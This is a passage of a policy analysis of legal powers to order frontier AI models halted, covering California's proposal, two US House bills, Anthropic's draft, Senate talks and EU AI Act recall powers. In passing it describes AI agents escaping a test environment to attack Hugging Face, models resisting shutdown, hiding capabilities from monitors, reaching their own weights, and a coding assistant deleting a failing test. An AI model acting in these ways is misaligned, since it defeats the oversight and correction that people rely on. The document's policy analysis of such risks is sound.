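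Both suits may lead to useful orders, but neither looks like a way to stop a model in an emergency. Bonta filed four months after the attack on Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had restricted access to the research model involved, so an urgent order would have achieved less.

### Could a governor simply declare an emergency?

California's strongest existing power may come from its general emergency law. Under the California Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when conditions put people and property in extreme peril and are likely to be more than any single county can handle. The act lists fire, flood, epidemic and "cyberterrorism" as examples and also covers other conditions. The governor may then exercise all of the state's police power, its basic authority to protect health and safety, in the affected area and issue orders that have the force of law.

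Newsom used this act in March 2020 to order Californians to stay at home, which closed much of the state's economy. An order to one company to suspend one model would be small by comparison, and no judge would have to approve it first. If AI agents were shutting down hospitals across several counties, a court might well accept that the emergency was real and that stopping them was reasonable.

This authority is unclear for several reasons. The act was written for disasters and does not specify what evidence would justify halting a model, or whether the governor must try milder measures first. It would be hard to invoke before harm is visible, because a laboratory's worrying test results do not obviously amount to "extreme peril". Disobeying an emergency order is only a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or up to six months in jail, so the state would need a court injunction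 to put real pressure on a large company. Newsom's administration has asked for a new power instead of claiming that it already has this one.

Other governors may have less power. At the start of the pandemic, New York's legislature gave the governor broad power to issue directives, but it withdrew that power in March 2021. The governor can still suspend state laws during a disaster, but suspending a law does not require a company to do anything.

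### The November 2026 proposal

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws by 16 November. He asked how the state could require a kill switch and how developers should report loss of control. CalMatters attributes his change of position to growing public alarm over cyberattacks by AI agents.

The California Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with Cal OES and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The report is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later.

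California's proposal would let state officials order a model to halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. The developer would have to obey immediately, even if it challenged the order and asked a court to suspend it. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required the state to persuade a judge first.

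Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. They might therefore have to disable an agent's internet access before they could suspend the whole model. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes this as a system of layered interventions instead of a single switch. The state would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate the incident and update its safety guidance.

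The power is meant as a backstop. Officials could use it against an imminently dangerous system if the company behind it "cannot or will not contain it", according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The earlier example of an agent that locks hospital records fits this description well. Lutnick's June order against Fable 5 would have been much harder to justify under this standard, because Anthropic could have disputed the claim that it could not contain the problem. It could also have disputed the danger by showing that weaker models found the same software flaws.

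The report pairs this power with a duty on developers. Companies with large AI systems would have to show that they could shut their models down in an emergency, CalMatters reports. In Newsweek, the lawyer Parag Amin compares a legally required kill switch to a fire extinguisher that a business must keep. That comparison fits the duty on developers, but the state's power is closer to a fire marshal's power to order everyone out of a building. SB 1047 included only the duty on developers.

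Officials could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they used for this purpose. A cap could apply to a model that a company uses only internally, without restricting the model's other uses. Officials might impose a cap earlier than a shutdown order because it would not depend on an emergency, but they would need to distinguish ordinary programming help from self-improvement.

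### How officials would learn of the danger

Officials need to know that something is wrong before they can halt a model. The report would shorten the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from fifteen days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. That is a large improvement, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about sixty hours. If OpenAI had discovered the attack at the start and taken the full 48 hours to report it, the state would have had about half a day left to act. If OpenAI had discovered it late, the state would have been notified after the attack was over.

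Independent verification would give officials another source of information. The report proposes mandatory testing during training, development and deployment, and would require testers to send the state their unredacted findings. Officials could then know a model's weaknesses before an incident and need less time to judge whether the evidence was "compelling".

The reliability of those findings depends on the testers' independence. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. According to CalMatters, the report proposes licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those who are not independent or competent enough, and considering having the state assign evaluations. Assignment seems the most useful of these, because an auditor the company cannot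 replace has less reason to soften a finding.

### What a statute would still have to settle

The phrase "cannot or will not contain it" could cause the most trouble. A developer will rarely admit that it has lost control, and may believe that its engineers need only another hour. If officials must wait until the developer has failed, they lose the speed that justifies acting before a judge has ruled, but if they may act whenever they doubt its assurances, the condition provides little protection. A bill could set a short deadline for the developer to show that the system is contained, and treat silence as a failure to contain it.

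The proposal also leaves it to the developer to start the court case. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, an emergency order lapses unless the government sues within sixty days. The burden of suing may matter little to OpenAI or Anthropic, since a company with a suspended product has a strong reason to sue quickly. It would matter more to a smaller developer, or to one that feared provoking the official who decides when the model can return. Legislators could adopt a rule like the Clean Air Act's and require the state to go to court to defend its order within a few weeks.

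A California order would need to work outside the state as well. A company might try to comply by cutting off only Californian customers, which would not protect a Californian hospital from an agent run by a customer in Texas. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so a California court can order them to act wherever their servers are. They might argue that the state was unconstitutionally regulating business elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law on pork merely because it affected farmers in other states. That helps California, but the case was about goods sold inside the state, and an order to stop serving customers everywhere goes further.

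### The timetable

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. According to Saxena, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within thirty days, before he leaves office. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December and can introduce new bills then.

That schedule is very tight. In a regular session, California's constitution prevents either house from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the members waive the wait. Without that waiver, a bill introduced on 7 December would have to wait until 7 January, after Newsom has left office. A special session, which he raised as a possibility in September, would avoid the wait. Even then, the law would not take effect until about three months after the session ended, unless two-thirds of each house passed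 it as an urgent measure.

Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly on the proposal, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In a statement quoted by CalMatters, he said he wanted to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, also welcomed the report, but singled out the independent evaluation of models. A company can support outside testing without accepting that an official may shut down its product, and the shutdown clause is likely to meet the most resistance in a bill. Wiener will not be in Sacramento to negotiate it, because he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November.

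## What powers would the bills in Congress create?

Two bills in the House of Representatives would let a federal official order an American company, without first asking a judge, to stop running a frontier model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after a model had misbehaved, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act when a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft that would require the Commerce Department to get a judge's approval, and three senators have negotiated over another text without announcing a deal. Congress had passed none of these by 4 December 2026, and the two House bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

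### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the means of suspending or shutting down their systems, and would let the government order a company to use them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's networks and utilities. Summaries of the bill, such as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), tend to mention only the companies' duty and leave out the government's power to give orders.

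The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. SB 1047 used the same figure but also required a minimum number of computing operations. The bill covers a company if it runs such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and together with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial services are exempt. CISA would have to revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so officials could extend the law to smaller companies.

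The $500 million has to come from "such technology", a test that is awkward to apply because AI companies replace their models every few months. If each model counts separately, a new one would have no sales from the previous year, so the law would not cover it at the time when officials know least about it. A court might avoid that result by treating a company's successive models as one technology. The definition would be harder to apply to a research model that no customer has used, like the one in OpenAI's July test. The law would probably also not cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, since it offers no hosted service.

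### The capability that companies must keep

Within 90 days, CISA would have to write a rule requiring each company to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Suspending individual accounts could spare other users a blanket cutoff like Anthropic's in June.

CISA would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, depending on how severe and immediate the danger was. A company might slow the system's output, reduce its computing power or disable one capability before suspending the whole service. It might also move a customer that depends on the system, such as a hospital, to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill only requires CISA to "consider" these measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, so the final rule could omit the milder steps.

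### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

Three other kinds of incident could lead to an order even if they caused no harm. A model might interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or conceal a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system. The third kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives serious examples, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but its general wording is much looser and arguably covers a coding assistant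 that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. The main protection against an overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws. Without that exception, a laboratory would have to report an incident every time a safety test found a flaw. The exception also means that no test result could justify an order. If evaluators found that a public model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident outside the laboratory. The Amazon jailbreak research could not have justified an order either. OpenAI could have invoked the exception after its agents attacked Hugging Face, although the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment and the agents had left their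 environment.

Companies would have fifteen days to report an incident, which is a long time because the Secretary could not use this power without knowing that an incident had occurred.

### How an order would work

The order would bind the company immediately. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how the system has been operating) and tell users how the order affected them. It would then have to confirm that it had complied, and CISA would verify this by audit or inspection. The duty to preserve evidence would help fill one of the gaps that Perez found in existing AI rules.

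A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within sixty days of the order. The company would have to obey the order in the meantime unless the court suspended it.

This power is similar to the FAA's power to ground aircraft, including the sixty-day limit for going to court, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. The FAA's statute at least requires the agency to begin a proceeding about the emergency. If the Secretary suspended a company's model, the company could argue after some months that the order was no longer proportionate, but it would have no published list of repairs to complete.

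### What defiance would cost

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Violating the emergency provisions for 30 days would cost a company at most $600 million. That is 120% of a year's revenue from the technology for a company at the bill's $500 million revenue threshold, but 1.5% for a company with $40 billion in revenue.

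The larger company would take in about $3.3 billion over those thirty days, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep most of that revenue. Any company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more each day than the daily fine. Profit would be a better measure than revenue because running a model is expensive, but a fixed fine is a weaker threat to the companies most likely to have the most capable models.

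The fines would also be delayed, because the Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. The bill contains no criminal penalties. It does allow the Attorney General to ask a federal court to enforce the order, which would be the quickest way to overcome a refusal. A company that then disobeyed the court could be held in contempt.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

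Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the bill would let the government stop the deployment of dangerous models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* mentions transparency, audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, but not this power.

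The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier audit duties depend on a company's revenue and spending, which fits the focus on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models that Representative Scott Franklin describes in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The emergency power has no revenue floor, so it would cover a start-up that had trained one very large model and sold nothing. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the emergency power would not cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

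To issue a final order, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
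- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

This is a much higher bar than 10 deaths or $100 million, but the Secretary could act on test results before anyone had died. The Secretary could also act against a model that helped a terrorist by following instructions. "Imminent" is weaker than it sounds, because the bill defines the phrase it appears in as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Under a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the disaster itself could be months away. A company would reply that this reading gives the word "imminent" no effect.

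The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The Secretary might therefore have no authority over a model that the Pentagon was using lawfully, at least for that use.

### From a provisional order to a court

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination. The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, but if the danger was too imminent, the Secretary could skip both and explain why in writing.

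If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the company would have until 11 March to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department. If it made the request on the last day, the department would have to hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. The company would be entitled to see the information behind the order, and the department would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

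The company would have to wait for a final order before asking a federal judge in Washington to decide whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. Until then, courts could hear only a claim that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose its main product for 45 days without ordinary court review.

The bill also leaves a gap in court review. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, there would be no final order to challenge, and no court would decide whether the halt had been lawful. The Secretary could not issue the same provisional order again without materially different facts, but one order would have been long enough for Lutnick in June, when Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks.

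In other respects, the FRONTIER Act is the more complete of the two House bills. Each order must state the criteria for rescinding it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order once the company meets those criteria. A company can apply for rescission at any time and must receive an answer within fourteen days. If Commerce has published methods for assessing the risk, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding needed for a final order. These terms address most of Rozenshtein's complaint that the June letter had no standards.

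An order can be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access. By default, it also applies to fine-tuned versions and to later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. It binds anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer, which would include a cloud company that kept serving the model.

Violations carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, half the Kill Switch Act's maximum. Over thirty days, fines could reach $300 million, which is 60% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year but 0.75% for one that makes $40 billion. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to do so, could also go to prison for up to ten years. That might deter a chief executive who would treat the fine as a business expense. The Attorney General could also get an injunction without proving irreparable harm.

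### How Commerce would learn of the danger

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those that had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. If that organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary for a possible emergency order.

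The referral duty covers internal use as well as public releases. It gives someone outside both the company and the government a formal role in starting a halt, which the Kill Switch Act does not. The Secretary could still reject the referral. The bill also gives the final decision to the Secretary rather than the new Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would presumably have more of the technical expertise.

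### What other officials would lose

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer use the Defense Production Act or the Communications Act for that purpose. The FTC might be unable to seek an injunction on that ground, though it could still sue a developer for misleading customers.

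The restriction covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so whether it would stop another export letter like Lutnick's depends on the government's reason. A government lawyer could have argued that Lutnick's stated concern, foreign military intelligence, was a different ground. Anthropic would have pointed to Sacks's account of the jailbreak, and a judge would have had to decide what the real reason was.

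The two House bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a halt after a $100 million incident, but not on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, because the Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8. Representative Suhas Subramanyam has cosponsored both bills, so he seems to think they can coexist, but Congress would need to add a sentence explaining how.

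### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, after a Politico report, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. The News describes a threshold almost identical to the FRONTIER Act's: an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its creator's control.

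The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other department, agency or officer could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. The department's power would resemble the Labor Secretary's power over dangerous workplaces. Evaluators from a Commerce registry could examine laboratories and would have to report an imminent threat within 72 hours. The laboratories could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

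Anthropic would be subject to the law it has drafted, and in June it lost two products to an order that no judge had approved, so it has an interest in a high threshold and a court hearing. The draft's 50-death threshold is nearly the same as those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so it is not evidence that Anthropic tilted the draft in its own favour. The draft favours developers most by requiring the government to go to court first, and it differs from both House bills on this point.

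### The Senate negotiations

John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, has been working on a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Most public information about the bill comes from aides and lobbyists. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products.

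*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) presents the draft as a power to block models. But according to Reuters, negotiators were still debating how much power the government should have and how to involve federal courts when it wanted to stop a release. A power to stop releases would not necessarily extend to a model already in use.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, cited unnamed sources who said the senators had been close to a proposal before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold (relayed by Newsquawk, 2026). If the report is accurate, Anthropic helped delay one version of a federal halt power, although it publicly supports such a power.

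### Other proposals

Several lawmakers announced plans in September that would affect deployed models less directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence", which their summary defines partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance". A ban on deployment could apply to a model already in use, but only if officials agreed that it met that definition. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards agency write guidance on finding and controlling AI agents. WLRN's description of the bill includes no power to order a halt. Representative Ro Khanna's plan, according to Semafor, calls for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

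### What would happen to state law

Members of Congress have disagreed more openly about whether federal law should displace state law, known as preemption, than about the power to halt a model. A federal statute that preempts state law could weaken California's plans while creating a power that a federal official might decline to use.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no general preemption clause. The only state laws it overrides are open-records rules, which would not apply to the information that companies submit under the bill. A state could keep or create its own shutdown power, though a company might argue that a particular state order conflicted with a federal one.

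Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. These areas do not include emergency shutdowns, so California's proposed power to halt a model might survive, but its 48-hour reporting deadline and mandatory testing would not. State officials would therefore lose much of the information they need to use that power. State attorneys general could recover some of it by opting in to receive the federal reports and suing to enforce the federal reporting duties.

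The word "new" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that a state creates after the bill becomes law. The second reading would leave SB 53 in force. Trahan's office takes the first reading, since it says the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). General laws that do not single out AI developers would survive on either reading, so Bonta could continue his unfair-competition and nuisance claims against OpenAI.

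The three-year limit on preemption that some reports mention comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June and later split into separate bills. The draft would have displaced state laws on how developers build models, but the preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He objected that the draft would turn the minimum requirements set by state laws into a federal maximum. The preemption in Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

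Anthropic's draft would override some state laws in the three areas that section 9 covers. The Senate negotiators also wanted to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Under negotiation; possibly a court |
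| Trigger | An incident that has occurred, including 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Imminent threat on nearly the same scale | A model the government considers unsafe |
| Internal use | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Binding before court review | Yes | Yes | No | Not settled |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Not reported | Not reported |
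| Maximum penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; ten years in prison | Not reported | Not reported |
| State laws displaced | Open-records laws only | Disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | Some laws in the same areas | Laws on certain AI risks |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | In committee | In committee | Circulated to lawmakers | No deal announced |

### Where the bills stand after the elections

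Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July. PolicyRisk lists cosponsors from both parties, including Ami Bera and the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna. The most recent joined on 5 October, and PolicyRisk lists no recorded vote. Obernolte and Trahan also introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it has three sponsors from each party, including them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that Congress could combine the pieces of his package for a floor vote in December.

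If a bill has not become law when a Congress ends, its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it gets a new number and goes back to committee. They can use the same text, but earlier committee work and votes do not carry over. This rule also applies to the Remote Access Security Act, the export-control bill that the House has passed.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the next House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte, Thune and Cruz will all be in the minority, so Democrats will decide which bills get hearings. They have not agreed on who should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee, while Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, told reporters he would want to see the specifics, according to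 WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Cruz called the idea senseless but said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Leaving stronger state laws in place would remove the main threat to California's plans, but the changes could lose the bill some Republican support.

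Trump is the larger obstacle. In September he said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign he would not sign new rules for AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts an "uphill battle". In the Senate, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted yes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Supporters might do better by adding a halt power to a bill Trump wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Lawmakers from both parties are already trying to attach limits on chip exports to that bill.

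## Can the European Union order a model off the market?

The EU can order a model off the market, at least within its own territory. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model without asking a judge first. This power comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026 through the Omnibus package. The Commission had not announced any use of the power by 4 December. It suits officials who have weeks or months to build a case. The Commission also has a faster emergency power, but it gave itself that power in a procedural regulation, and a developer could argue that it had no right to do so.

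### The recall power

The central provision is *Article 93* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) comply with duties such as those on documentation and copyright, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

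Recall is the most drastic of these measures and has the fewest conditions. The Commission can request action on a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". The recall clause contains no requirement for an evaluation, a breach or a particular level of danger. It also is not limited to the most powerful models, so on its wording the Commission could withdraw a small one over its copyright policy. EU courts would not allow that if a milder measure would work, because EU law requires official action to be proportionate. But a developer still cannot tell from the Act how dangerous a model would have to be for the Commission to recall it.

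Most frontier models fall into the Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Commission counts loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

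### From a warning to a recall

According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, a group of 60 independent experts is responsible for alerting the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act, to systemic risks. Under *Article 90*, the panel can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". At least a simple majority of members must agree (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), which means 31 of the 60. The alert allows the Commission to investigate but does not oblige it to.

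Officials can also start without the panel. A company that has built a product on someone else's model can file a complaint, and a developer's employees can use an anonymous whistleblower channel. An ordinary victim, such as a hospital attacked by an AI agent, has neither option. The hospital could write to the AI Office, but according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers.

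The Commission would then normally ask the developer for documents and information under *Article 91*, setting a deadline. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of national representatives. Evaluators can demand the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a procedural regulation that the Commission adopted in July. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what they are testing. With that access, they could have tried the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak themselves.

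The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the case. Anthropic got Fable 5 back through a similar exchange of promises, but in Europe the Commission would have to make the deal binding by formal decision and could reopen the case if the developer broke its promises.

Article 93 does not require the Commission to take these steps before a recall if it already has the evidence. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

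### A request backed by a fine

Complying with a "request" under Article 93 is not optional, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure. A developer who argues otherwise might find little support in the amended Act's rules on information, under which a "simple request" creates no duty to answer but a "decision" does. The Act sets no fine for not answering a simple request, whereas it does set one for ignoring a request under Article 93.

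The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

For the larger provider, €600 million is about eleven days' turnover. If a quarter of its sales were in the EU, it would take in that amount there in just over six weeks, so a determined company could pay the fine and keep its model on the market. The Commission could fine it again, but only by making a new request and repeating the procedure. It cannot impose a penalty that grows with each day of refusal, because Article 101 authorises only fines, even though its passage on calculating amounts mentions a "periodic penalty payment".

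Under Article 93, the Commission cannot disconnect a model itself and needs the provider to do it. Press accounts can make this power sound more direct. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, describes Brussels as able to "cut off" companies' access to the EU market.

The Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it requests a recall. Article 94 applies this rule from the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, which also lets officials postpone the hearing until after they act in an urgent case. The provider then usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, and must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The EU courts can also cancel, reduce or increase any resulting fine.

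### How fast the Commission could act

The process has no overall deadline. The AI Office sent its first information requests on 29 August 2026, and the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. An evaluation would come after that. If the developer refused to withdraw the model, the Commission could not fine it for at least another 21 days, the minimum time the developer gets to answer the preliminary findings. In practice, fines take much longer. The Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

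The emergency power is in the procedural regulation, which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest makes a case urgent, the Commission may order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only evidence that appears at first sight to show an infringement (a prima facie finding). An official worried about a dangerous model could argue that its developer had failed in its duty to reduce systemic risk.

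The threat of such an order may be enough. In April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to suspend a rewards scheme in TikTok Lite, an app available in France and Spain, and gave the company two days to object. TikTok suspended the scheme before the deadline.

In that case, however, legislators had written the interim power into the Digital Services Act, whereas the AI Act has no such clause for models. The Commission added the power in an implementing regulation, a secondary rule meant to fill in details, relying on two articles that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines. Under EU law, an implementing regulation may not add anything essential to the law it implements, and a power to take a company's main product off the market at short notice looks fairly essential. Any developer that received an interim order would surely argue that the regulation could not create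 this power.

The Commission could point out in response that Article 93 already lets it remove a model and the hearing rule already allows for urgency, so the new clause arguably just combines the two. In *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), the Court of Justice also accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases because it needed them to do its job effectively, even though the regulation at the time did not mention them. That precedent probably gives the Commission the stronger argument, but no court has applied it to the AI Act.

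Even if the power survives, it is carelessly drafted. The regulation lets the Commission order interim measures "before opening proceedings", which, read literally, means the Commission loses the power once a formal case begins. The regulation sets no time limit for an interim order and no test for lifting one. Article 101 has no specific fine for disobeying an interim order, so the Commission would have to punish the underlying infringement or repeat the order as an Article 93 request.

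### Older models, open weights and internal use

Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and full enforcement against those models starts then, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The extra time matters less than it might because companies replace frontier models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cutoff. But a company could argue that a 2026 release built on an older base model also has until 2027 to comply, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large initial training run as the same model.

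Open-weight developers are exempt from some documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Article 93 therefore applies to them too. The Commission could make the developer stop offering the weights, but Article 93 gives it no power over people who have already downloaded them, unless those people have become providers themselves.

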